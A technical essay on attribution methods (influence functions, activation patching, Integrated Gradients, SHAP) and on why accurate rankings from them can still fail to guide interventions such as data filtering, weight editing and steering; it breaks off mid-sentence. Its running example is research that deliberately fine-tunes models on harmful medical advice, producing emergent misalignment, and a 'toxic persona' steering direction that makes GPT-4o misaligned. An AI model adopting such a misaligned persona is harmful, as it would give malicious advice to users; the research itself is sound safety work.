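# When importance rankings are right but interventions based on them fail

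## Attribution scores and the changes people make with them

In machine learning, an attribution method gives each item on a list a number, called an attribution score, that measures how much the item contributes to a model's behaviour. The behaviour might be a language model's answer to a question, and the items might be documents in the training set, parts of the network, or words in the question. Separate research communities developed the methods for each kind of item. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods and argues that they mostly share techniques (changing something and observing the output, taking gradients, or fitting a simple linear model) and differ in what they score.

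Researchers deliberately build language models that give bad medical advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions with wrong answers, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on them, which means they trained it a little further. Models trained on wrong advice in one narrow field also gave malicious or illegal suggestions on unrelated prompts, a spread that researchers call emergent misalignment. Smaller models do the same. The forum post *model organisms for emergent misalignment* reports fine-tuning nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with half a billion to 32 billion parameters, all of which became misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a widely used set of 7,049 harmful medical answers that comes with matched good answers as a control.

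Suppose somebody asks such a model about a pressure in the chest and it recommends waiting a week. Training-data attribution scores each of the several thousand training answers by how much it contributed to that reply. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as layers, attention heads (the units that move information between word positions) or learned features. Feature attribution scores the pieces of the input, which here are the words of the prompt. In "feature attribution", a feature is a word, a pixel or a table column, but people who study the inside of networks use "feature" for a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

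### Interventions and their effects

An intervention is a deliberate change to the data, weights, activations or input, made to change what the model does. Its causal effect is the difference in behaviour between the model with that intervention and the model without it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, define this for training data by comparing two trained models. In symbols,

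$$\text{effect}(o, S) = B(\theta_{\text{changed}}) - B(\theta_{\text{original}}),$$

where $B$ is some measure of the behaviour, $S$ is the set of examples, $o$ is the operation on them, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters that come out of training, with the operation or without it. The notation has a slot for the operation as well as one for the examples, and the first is easy to forget. Nobody can give the effect of training document 4,012 until they have settled what happens to document 4,012.

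An engineer could delete the training example, count it twice, or keep the patient's question and replace the harmful answer with a sound one. The engineer could also leave the data alone and edit the trained weights. These changes can have very different effects. Suppose the model is just the average of ten training values, that average is 5, and one of the values is 14. Deleting the 14 lowers the average by 1, counting it twice raises the average by about 0.82, and replacing it with −6 lowers the average by 2. The value's original attribution score is the same in all three cases.

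This also happens in real models. Luo and colleagues used attribution scores to select training examples for four open-weight language models, then deleted, doubled or rewrote those examples. They measured how readily the models declined to answer questions that have no answer. Deleting and doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting the responses changed the behaviour strongly in either direction. Someone who had tried only deletion might well have concluded that the scores had failed to identify examples that affect this behaviour.

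### Influence functions

The direct way to measure how one training example affected a model is to remove it, retrain, and compare the two models. Doing this for a whole dataset takes one training run per example, which is impractical for a large model. The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017, estimates the effect of removing each example using a single trained model.

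Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive it by giving one training example $z_m$ an adjustable extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective:

$$\theta^{\star}(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, and $N$ is the number of examples. At $\epsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training. Setting $\epsilon = -1/N$ cancels the example, which amounts to removing it, and $\epsilon = +1/N$ adds a second copy. The influence of the example on some quantity $f$ is the slope of $f$ at $\epsilon = 0$, and under suitable conditions calculus gives it in closed form:

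$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, \mathbf{H}^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_m, \theta^\star)$ is the example gradient: the direction in which to move the parameters so that the loss on this example rises fastest. The minus sign at the front reverses it, which gives the direction in which training on the example pushes the model.
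- $\mathbf{H}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the whole training loss. The Hessian records how steeply that loss curves in each direction. Its inverse shrinks the push where the curve is steep, since a small move there already costs a lot on the other examples, and stretches it where the curve is flat.
- $\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)$ is the target gradient: the direction that raises the quantity of interest, for instance the log-probability of telling the patient to wait a week.

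Their product measures how far a little more weight on this example would move the model towards the harmful answer. With this choice of $f$, a large positive score means the example may be contributing to that answer. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) instead uses the loss on a test example as $f$, so a positive score means the training example hurts the prediction. Readers of an influence table therefore need to check which $f$ was used.

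The choice of $f$ also needs care. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) wanted a target gradient for general misalignment in models fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had another language model grade them, and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore get weights of opposite sign, and whatever they have in common, such as being written in English, largely cancels.

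The formula estimates the effect of an infinitesimal reweighting. Deletion is a finite step in the same direction, so using the score to predict its effect is a linear approximation, which is accurate only if the curve stays close to its tangent line. In the toy case the slope is 14 − 5 = 9. The tangent line predicts −0.9 for deleting the value and +0.9 for doubling it, reasonably close to the true effects of −1 and about +0.82. The calculation cannot predict the change of −2 from rewriting the value, because a rewritten example has a different gradient. Luo and colleagues say explicitly that their method uses the influence score to choose which examples to rewrite, not to predict the effect of rewriting them.

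Neural networks add difficulties that an average does not have. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, and many different parameter settings may fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian has no inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace it with a better-behaved approximation and add a small constant, called damping, that guarantees an inverse. The matrix is also very large. For a model with $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. The approximation they use, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the result using the measured variation of the gradients along each direction those matrices define. The product of target gradient and inverse curvature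 takes a lot of computation, but it is computed only once per question. Each training example then requires one gradient and one dot product. Grosse and colleagues applied this method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Grosse and colleagues state that for neural networks, the influence estimate is a poor match to the retraining experiment that motivated it. It comes closer to measuring how the finished model would change if it adjusted to the example while its parameters, and its outputs on everything else, stayed near where they were. They checked their scores against this local change and left open how well it captures what happens over a full training run. So for large models, an influence score is not a direct estimate of what deleting an example would do.

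### Activation patching

Changing what goes on inside a model during a single run requires no retraining, so with components researchers can often carry out the intervention itself. The standard tool is activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the procedure in six steps, with factual recall as the example:

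1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose which activations to patch, for instance the output of one layer.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save those activations.
4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the chosen activations with the saved ones.
5. Measure how the output has changed, for instance how far it has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
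6. Repeat for every layer or head of interest.

The size of the shift in step 5 is the component's score. If the output changes to "Paris", the patched activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. *PatchLens* (2026), discussing a similar experiment with the Eiffel Tower, interprets no change as meaning that the relevant information was elsewhere. For the medical model, one might pair a question it answers dangerously with a nearly identical one it answers well.

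A patching score depends a good deal on how the experimenter set up the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. If a circuit produces the answer only when parts A and B both work, restoring A alone in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still broken, but breaking A alone in the normal run removes the answer. A therefore scores zero in the first experiment and close to the maximum in the second, and both measurements are correct. If either part alone can produce the answer, the results are reversed, so restoring A brings the answer back and breaking A has no effect.

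The results also depend on the prompts. Swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum identifies components that handle landmarks but misses those that register an English sentence about a location, because both prompts are such sentences. Even with the prompts fixed, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the input and different measures of the output could lead to different conclusions about the same model. Patching measures a real causal effect, but it is the effect of swapping one activation on a given set of prompts, which is a different intervention from rewriting the weights of the same layer.

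### Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most common methods for scoring inputs, both compare the actual input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or a text whose word vectors are all zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to each feature along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies by the feature's total change: $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))/\partial x_i \, d\alpha$. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. They are calculated by switching the features from baseline to actual value one at a time, crediting each with the resulting change in output, and averaging over every possible order. SHAP approximates that average because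 the number of orders grows too quickly to try them all. In both methods the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness, but the methods can still disagree about individual features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to $x_1$, while the Shapley calculation gives each feature one half, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. Neither score is a safe guide to changing $x_2$, because setting it to zero reduces the output to zero despite its Integrated Gradients score of zero, and moving it from 3 to 2.9 or 3.1 has no effect despite its Shapley score of one half.

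### What people want to do with the scores

Safety researchers want to use attribution scores in several ways, all of which involve changing something or making a decision about it.

The most direct change is filtering, which means removing the training examples behind a harmful trait and retraining the model. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of bad career advice with the highest scores, the rate of misaligned answers fell from about 45% to 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it. Every example was bad advice, so the scores reflected a finer distinction than good versus bad, but removing the highest-scoring examples still left most of the misalignment in place.

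Editing changes a model's weights. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) arranges much of the work on model internals as a pipeline in which researchers first find the components responsible for a behaviour and then act on them. This pipeline rests on the assumption that the way to change a behaviour is to change the components that produce it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption for stored facts, using a variety of activation patching called causal tracing, and found that it did not hold.

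Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Wang and colleagues looked for such directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units at a time, each with its own direction. Out of 2.1 million units, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice and steered with each one. The unit they named the "toxic persona" affected misalignment most. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less so. It ranked only tenth by rise in activity, and they found it by testing the candidates with steering rather than simply taking the top of the list. Such directions can also be used to screen data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes a proposal to project training sets onto "persona vectors"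 and flag the suspicious ones before fine-tuning.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) discusses auditing and recourse as uses of attribution scores. In an audit, a hospital may want to know whether a diagnostic model relies on a watermark in the corner of an X-ray. In recourse, a person whom a model has turned down asks which of their details to change. In both cases, someone reads an input's score as a forecast of what will happen when that input changes. The paper shows that for methods like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a positive score does not in general mean that raising the feature raises the output.

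These uses need different things from a score. Someone filtering data needs to know the combined effect of a few hundred deletions and whether it is large enough. Someone editing weights needs to know the layer where a change will work, and someone steering needs a strength that changes the behaviour without making the answers nonsensical. Yet researchers often grade attribution methods only on order. They use a rank correlation, which ignores the sizes of the scores, or the linear datamodeling score, which applies a rank correlation to models retrained on random subsets of the data. The influence scores in the toy average would get a perfect grade on such a test because they put all ten values in the order of their true deletion effects, even though they understate every effect by a tenth. That error is harmless, but the grade would still be perfect if every score were off by a factor of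 a hundred, or if the planned intervention were a rewrite instead of a deletion.

When an intervention guided by attribution fails, the ranking may have been wrong or unchecked, in which case a better attribution method might fix the problem. The ranking may also have been right and the intervention failed anyway. Is a correct ranking enough for filtering, editing, steering or auditing to work?

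## What a rank correlation measures and what it ignores

Whether a correct ranking is enough depends on what people mean by correct. Researchers mostly mean a high value of Spearman's rank correlation. To compute it for a set of training examples, they sort the examples by attribution score, sort them again by measured causal effect, and count how many places each one moves between the two lists. With $m$ examples and no ties, the coefficient is

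$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places example $i$ moves. Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give something near 0. Only places in the lists enter the formula. Two neighbours on a list are one place apart whether their effects differ by a hair or by a factor of fifty.

### The linear datamodeling score

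Removing training examples one at a time takes so many retrainings that researchers usually compare groups of examples instead. This approach goes back to *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022). *Datamodels* trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset. For every test image, it then fitted a linear formula, a "datamodel", that predicts a classifier's output from the list of images used to train it. Each training image's weight in the formula is its attribution score. The paper judged the fit by mean squared error, which, unlike a rank correlation, depends on the sizes of the predictions.

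Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this into a test that any attribution method can take, with a rank correlation in place of the squared error. Their linear datamodeling score takes five steps:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training set, each containing half of it.
2. Train five models on each subset and average their outputs on one test example. The averaging is there because two models trained on the same data still differ.
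3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. This sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute Spearman's coefficient between the 100 averaged outputs and the 100 sums.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 2,000 test examples, using the same 500 models, and average the results.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose four training examples, A to D, have attribution scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0, and we retrain the model on every possible pair.

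| Subset | Summed scores | Rank | Output after retraining | Rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, C | 5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| A, D | 4 | 3 | 1.7 | 3 | 0 |
| B, C | 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| B, D | 2 | 5 | 1.0 | 4 | 1 |
| C, D | 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Multiplying all four attribution scores by 100 doesn't change it, and neither does adding 10 to each, because every subset holds two examples and every sum rises by 20. Changing the scores relative to one another can change the correlation, even if the examples stay in the same order. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 0 keep that order, but the pair B, C now overtakes A, D and the correlation drops to 0.77.

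If effects are additive, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between summed scores and summed effects over random subsets of a fixed size equals the Pearson correlation between individual scores and individual effects. The linear datamodeling score uses the ranks of the sums, but in practice the two versions nearly agree. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared them in 220 settings and found that they differed by at most about 0.02.

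The score is still widely used. Vary and colleagues call it a standard metric in a paper on computing it with fewer retrainings. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, and *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image generators trained on paintings.

Reported rank correlations are often far below 1. Vary and colleagues report 0.46 for influence scores computed with EK-FAC on GPT-2, a small language model, even after averaging the scores from ten trained models. On two simulated robots, Liu and colleagues reached 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, an older method that compares gradients and ignores later training. Noise in the test causes some of the shortfall. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Vary and colleagues estimate that the randomness of training causes 3.4 times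 as much variance in the output as the choice of subset does. By their formula, even a perfect method would score about 0.75 with five models per subset. On GPT-2, the ceiling is about 0.96 by the same calculation, so noise explains little of the gap there. A paper may therefore report the best score in its comparison without having shown that its ranking is right, so a failed intervention based on such scores is weak evidence against rankings in general.

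### Size

Suppose that removing five training documents, one at a time, would lower a model's rate of harmful answers by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percentage points, and that an attribution method predicts 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The two orders match, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. An engineer who needs a 15-point reduction adds up the predictions, gets 3 points for all five documents, and concludes that filtering cannot work. If the effects are additive, removing the first two documents would have lowered the rate by 18 points.

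The coefficient doesn't reflect overestimates either. With predictions of 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, it is again 1, but when the engineer removes one document and expects a drop of 20 points, the actual drop is 10.

The Pearson correlation would also miss the error, since it is exactly 1 in both cases too. Detecting the error requires a measure in the units of the effect, such as the average squared error or the slope of a line that predicts true effects from scores. That slope should be 1, but it is 10 in the first case. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) point out that a rank correlation stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions, so it cannot test their magnitude. They report squared-error measures for predicted outcomes and for the effects of removals, and treat the linear datamodeling score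 as a supplement.

### The top of the list

Spearman's formula gives every part of the list the same weight, but someone who plans to act on ten items cares mostly about the first ten places. Suppose a method ranks 100 items correctly except that it puts the most important one 20th, which moves the next 19 up by one place each. The squared differences are 19² for the misplaced item and 1 for each of the 19 that moved up, for a total of 380, and the coefficient is 0.998. Yet the top ten no longer include the item that matters most. If that item has an effect of 50 and the others have effects of about 1 each, the selected ten have a total effect of about 10, compared with about 59 for the correct ten.

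In a second ranking, the top is unchanged and the last 20 items are in reverse order. The squared differences add up to 2,660 and the coefficient drops to 0.984. By this measure the second ranking is seven times as far from perfect as the first, even though its top ten is exactly right.

The linear datamodeling score works on sums, so an example with a very large effect counts for more than one with a small effect, but a method can still get a high correlation while missing the strongest examples. Suppose the ten strongest examples out of 50,000 each account for 1% of the total variation in effects, and a method gives all ten an average score while scoring every other example perfectly. By the rule for additive effects, the correlation is about √0.9, or 0.95.

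Some researchers therefore check the top of the list separately. In *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, Li, Le and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on pictures with known subjects, styles and backgrounds. They report both the linear datamodeling score and the fraction of the ten highest-scoring training images that share the relevant attribute with a generated picture. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) uses a similar check and argues that the linear datamodeling score does not suit common concepts. If over half of the photographs in a dataset show an attribute, removing half of the data still leaves plenty that show it, and the model may learn the attribute anyway.

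Such retrieval checks examine the right part of the list, but they test resemblance rather than causal effect. Park and colleagues warn that the visual similarity of two images does not fully capture how much one affects the model's behaviour on the other. The brittleness test avoids this problem by counting how many of the highest-scoring training examples researchers must remove before the model's prediction changes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) reports this test alongside the linear datamodeling score.

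### Sign

Ranking items by the absolute value of their scores, as researchers sometimes do, can be reasonable. Ilyas and colleagues used the largest weights of either sign to find training images that resemble a test image. Images with large positive weights tended to come from the same class as the test image and those with large negative weights from a different class, but both resembled the test image. The sign made no difference for finding near-duplicates that had leaked from the test set into the training set.

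A rank correlation computed on absolute effects ignores their signs, which matter when choosing documents to remove. Suppose five documents contribute +10, −9, +6, −5 and +2 points to the rate of harmful answers, where a negative contribution lowers the rate. A method that gets all five absolute values right will have a rank correlation of 1 with the absolute effects. But deleting its top two documents removes one that raises the rate by 10 points and one that lowers it by 9, so the rate falls by only one point. Deleting the two documents with the most positive effects would have lowered it by 16.

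Keeping the signs does not fully solve this, because a rank correlation does not depend on where zero lies. If the true effects of four documents are 3, 1, −1 and −3 and their scores are 7, 5, 3 and 1, the rank correlation is 1. An engineer who deletes every document with a positive score will delete all four, and their effects will cancel out. The linear datamodeling score has the same limitation because its subsets are all the same size, so adding a constant to every attribution score shifts every sum equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

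### When a ranking is enough

An engineer who will delete exactly $k$ documents and wants the largest possible effect needs only the correct order, provided that effects add up, because swapping a chosen document for one lower on the list can never increase the total. Ilyas and colleagues use this fact to find the most damaging set of $k$ training images to remove, which under their linear formula is the $k$ images with the largest weights. But effects don't always add up, since two near-copies of a document can each look unimportant while the other is still there.

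The number $k$ also has to be chosen using information other than the scores. *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of decision based on estimated effects. Someone with a fixed budget treats the top $k$ cases and needs only a correct order. Someone who wants to act on every case whose effect exceeds a given amount also needs a cut-off. A correct order guarantees that the right cut-off exists, but it does not determine where on the list it falls.

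Ilyas and colleagues used a ranking of training images to choose which to remove first, and retraining to estimate how many they had to remove before a classifier got a given test image wrong. They removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, retrained each time, and interpolated between the measured outputs. To check the estimate, they increased it by 20%, removed that many images, and retrained again. For over 90% of the 300 test images they tried, the classifier then got the image wrong on average.

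Picking the top-ranked items also works reliably only when every intervention has the same downside. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) note in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that picking the largest effects may not be the best use of a budget when some cases cost more than others. With training data, the downside of deleting a document is losing whatever useful knowledge it taught. Suppose three documents contribute 10, 8 and 6 points to a harmful behaviour, deleting them lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by 5, 2 and 2 points, and the engineer can accept a loss of at most 5 points. Deleting the first document reaches that limit and reduces the harmful behaviour by 10 points, whereas deleting the other two reduces it by 14 points and lowers accuracy by only 4.

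Finally, the test has to use the same kind of intervention as the application. The linear datamodeling score tests the removal of a random half of the data, whereas a filter removes a small number of examples chosen for their high scores. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether their datamodels could predict the effects of small, chosen removals. They removed between 10 and 1,280 training images at a time, selected in five ways that included taking the highest weights, and compared predicted with actual changes. The rank correlation was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a second image dataset. This is good evidence that datamodels can predict such effects, but they took hundreds of thousands of training runs to fit, and methods that needed less compute did much worse at picking small, damaging sets. With datamodels, removing 40 training images for each test image was enough to make classifiers fail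 on a fifth of the test images. The best of the other methods tested needed more than 600.

The type of intervention also matters. For half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen training images changed the prediction, and so did mislabelling just 35. A score tested only against deletion may still rank images usefully for relabelling, but the deletion test doesn't show that it does.

### The case for ranking metrics

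Park and colleagues had good reasons for judging attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score, which measures how well a method predicts the results of training on random subsets. Inspecting the top-scoring examples by eye is subjective. Comparing scores with the effect of removing each example separately takes too much computation for large models. Results on a side task, such as finding mislabelled data, may depend too much on the details of that task. The linear datamodeling score requires training a few hundred models, but the same models can be used to evaluate any number of methods.

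A rank correlation compares only ranks, so it also doesn't need the scores to share a scale. An influence function estimates a change in some model output, but many other scores have no natural unit. For example, the score that Aivalis and colleagues propose multiplies a measure of image similarity by a bonus for shared history, such as one artist having taught the other. They describe the formula behind it as a "ranking-oriented surrogate". Requiring such a score to predict an output in the right units would rule it out before anyone learned whether it picks useful examples. With a rank correlation, they could compare it directly with gradient-based methods.

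An error of scale can also be easy to fix. If every score is too small by the same factor, one measured removal is enough to find the factor. In the example with five documents, the engineer could delete the first one, see the rate drop by 10 points instead of the predicted 1, and multiply the remaining predictions by ten. Penalising a method heavily for such an error would be a mistake. This correction fails if the factor varies from one document to the next, which can happen even when the rank correlation is perfect.

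Good decisions also don't always require accurate estimates. Fernández-Loría and Provost describe a firm that wants to send an offer to each customer if the offer would raise that customer's chance of buying by at least 1%. If the true effect on a customer is 3%, an estimate of 10% leads to the right decision and an estimate of 0.9% leads to the wrong one, although 0.9% is much closer to the truth.

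Fernández-Loría and Loría tested this idea on data from nearly 14 million users of an advertising platform that had shown ads at random. One model estimated how much an ad raised each person's chance of a conversion, such as a purchase. A second model predicted how likely each person was to convert, which is not a causal effect, and its scores were on average far larger than the true effects. But the second model was slightly better than the first at ranking people by the effect of the ad and at finding the 10% of people on whom the ad worked best.

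One explanation is that bias can keep noise from changing the ranking. If the true effects on two people differ by $\beta$, and the model's bias widens the gap by $\alpha$, the model ranks the two correctly whenever $\beta + \alpha$ is larger than the noise in the opposite direction. People who were likely to convert anyway also responded more to the ad, so the bias grew with the effect and widened the gaps between people's estimated effects. A less biased model would have estimated the effects more accurately but put more pairs in the wrong order.

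This is a strong argument for judging scores by the decisions they lead to, but the advertising case meets the conditions under which a ranking is enough. The budget covered a fixed tenth of the users, the comparison treated every ad as costing the same, the experiment tested the intervention the advertiser would use, and one person's response to an ad probably depends very little on who else sees it. An engineer filtering training data can often meet the first three conditions, but has much less reason to expect each document's effect to be independent of the other documents.

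## Measuring the true effect of training data

Testing a ranking of training examples means comparing it with their measured causal effects, which are themselves uncertain. The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to remove it and retrain the model, which is called leave-one-out retraining. But models trained on identical data also differ, because training starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in a random order, both determined by a number called the seed. If the runs with and without the example use different seeds, the difference between the resulting models combines the effect of the missing example with the effect of the seeds.

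Suppose the rate of harmful answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and removing one document lowers the average rate by 0.1 points. A run with the document and a run without it will typically differ by almost 3 points because of seed variation alone. An engineer would need about 3,200 runs of each kind to measure the document's effect with a standard error of 0.05 points.

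This noise also limits the correlation that any attribution method can reach. Suppose the true effects of the documents have standard deviation $\tau$, the seed changes the output with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the engineer averages $R$ independent runs for each removal. Even a perfect method can then expect a Pearson correlation of only about

$$\rho_{\max} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/R}}.$$

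The runs on the full dataset don't affect the ceiling because they are the same for every document. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the ceiling is 0.05 for one run per removal, 0.45 for 100 runs and 0.71 for 400. With one run per removal, it would be almost impossible to tell a perfect method from a useless one.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected error of a prediction in the same way. If $f(w)$ is the output of a model trained with weights $w$ on its examples, and $\hat f(w)$ is the prediction, then

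$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[f(w)].$$

A better attribution method can shrink the first term. The second comes from the randomness of training, and no method that uses only the data can reduce it.

### Influence functions and retraining

Early tests of influence functions on neural networks found that they agreed poorly with leave-one-out retraining, and some researchers concluded that the scores were fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the disagreement to five sources:

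- **Starting point.** The formula describes a small move away from the finished model, while retraining from scratch may end at a different solution.
- **Damping.** The constant that makes the curvature matrix invertible acts as a penalty on moving away from the finished parameters.
- **Unfinished training.** If the original run stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from training for longer and has nothing to do with the missing example.
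- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curve with its tangent.
- **The solver.** Software only approximates the product with the inverse curvature.

Linearisation and the solver introduce calculation errors, which were small in the networks that Bae and colleagues tested. Most of the disagreement between the formula and the retraining experiment came from the starting point, damping and unfinished training, which make the two measure different things.

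Bae and colleagues then wrote down an experiment that the formula does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It starts from the finished parameters $\theta^s$ and, to remove example $z$, solves

$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i), f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\mathcal{L}(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2.$$

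Here $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output on training input $x_i$. The Bregman divergence $D_i$ is the gap between the loss at the new output and the tangent to the loss at the old output, so it penalises changes to the model's existing predictions. The middle term raises the loss on the removed example, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their old values. Together, the terms make the model forget one example while changing as little else as possible. Grosse and colleagues used this local change to check their scores.

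To compare the formula with this experiment and with retraining, they removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of each network. These are the Spearman correlations with influence scores for five networks trained to recognise handwritten digits:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
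| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The retraining results are very uncertain because they come from only 20 removals, with one retraining for each. If two rankings were unrelated, their correlation over 20 items would have a standard error of about 0.23. In most rows, though, the agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance.

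Later work still uses this interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the usual damped formula as the exact influence for this modified problem. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It isn't enough for somebody who plans to delete documents and retrain, because a score can match the PBRF almost perfectly and still predict little about the retrained model.

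### Effects on a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, explain the poor correlations differently. They treat training as drawing one model from a distribution that depends on the dataset, and define the effect of an example $z$ as the difference between two distributions of outputs:

$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(\text{outputs with } z \,\|\, \text{outputs without } z\big).$$

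The difference $\Delta$ can be the change in the mean, which the linear datamodeling score tests, or the change in the variance. It can also be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Which training example looks most important can depend on whether we measure the change in the average prediction or in how much predictions vary between training runs. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. On handwritten digits, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence functions to pick examples whose removal should reduce this variance, and it fell when they retrained without those examples.

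Variance between training runs matters to an engineer who will train a single model and release it. Suppose every run produces a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time. After a document is removed from the training data, half the runs produce a model that never gives harmful answers, and the other half produce one that gives them 20% of the time. The average effect of the removal is zero, but the engineer now has an even chance of releasing a model that gives harmful answers twice as often.

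Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a low correlation on leave-one-out tests may simply mean there were too few training runs. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of results across runs, so it takes many runs to detect the change. In their own small experiments, common attribution methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, influence functions approximate the result of differentiating through an entire training run, even when the loss has many minima. On a small task, predicting the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. The proof assumes, among other things, that training settles quickly into a minimum, which may not hold for a language model whose training stops early. Noise and the mismatches that Bae and colleagues described could therefore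 both contribute to a low correlation, and telling them apart requires tests with many seeds.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran such a test on the small version of GPT-2. LoRIF is an influence method that stores a compressed gradient for each training example, so that it can answer many questions without recomputing them. The test had five steps:

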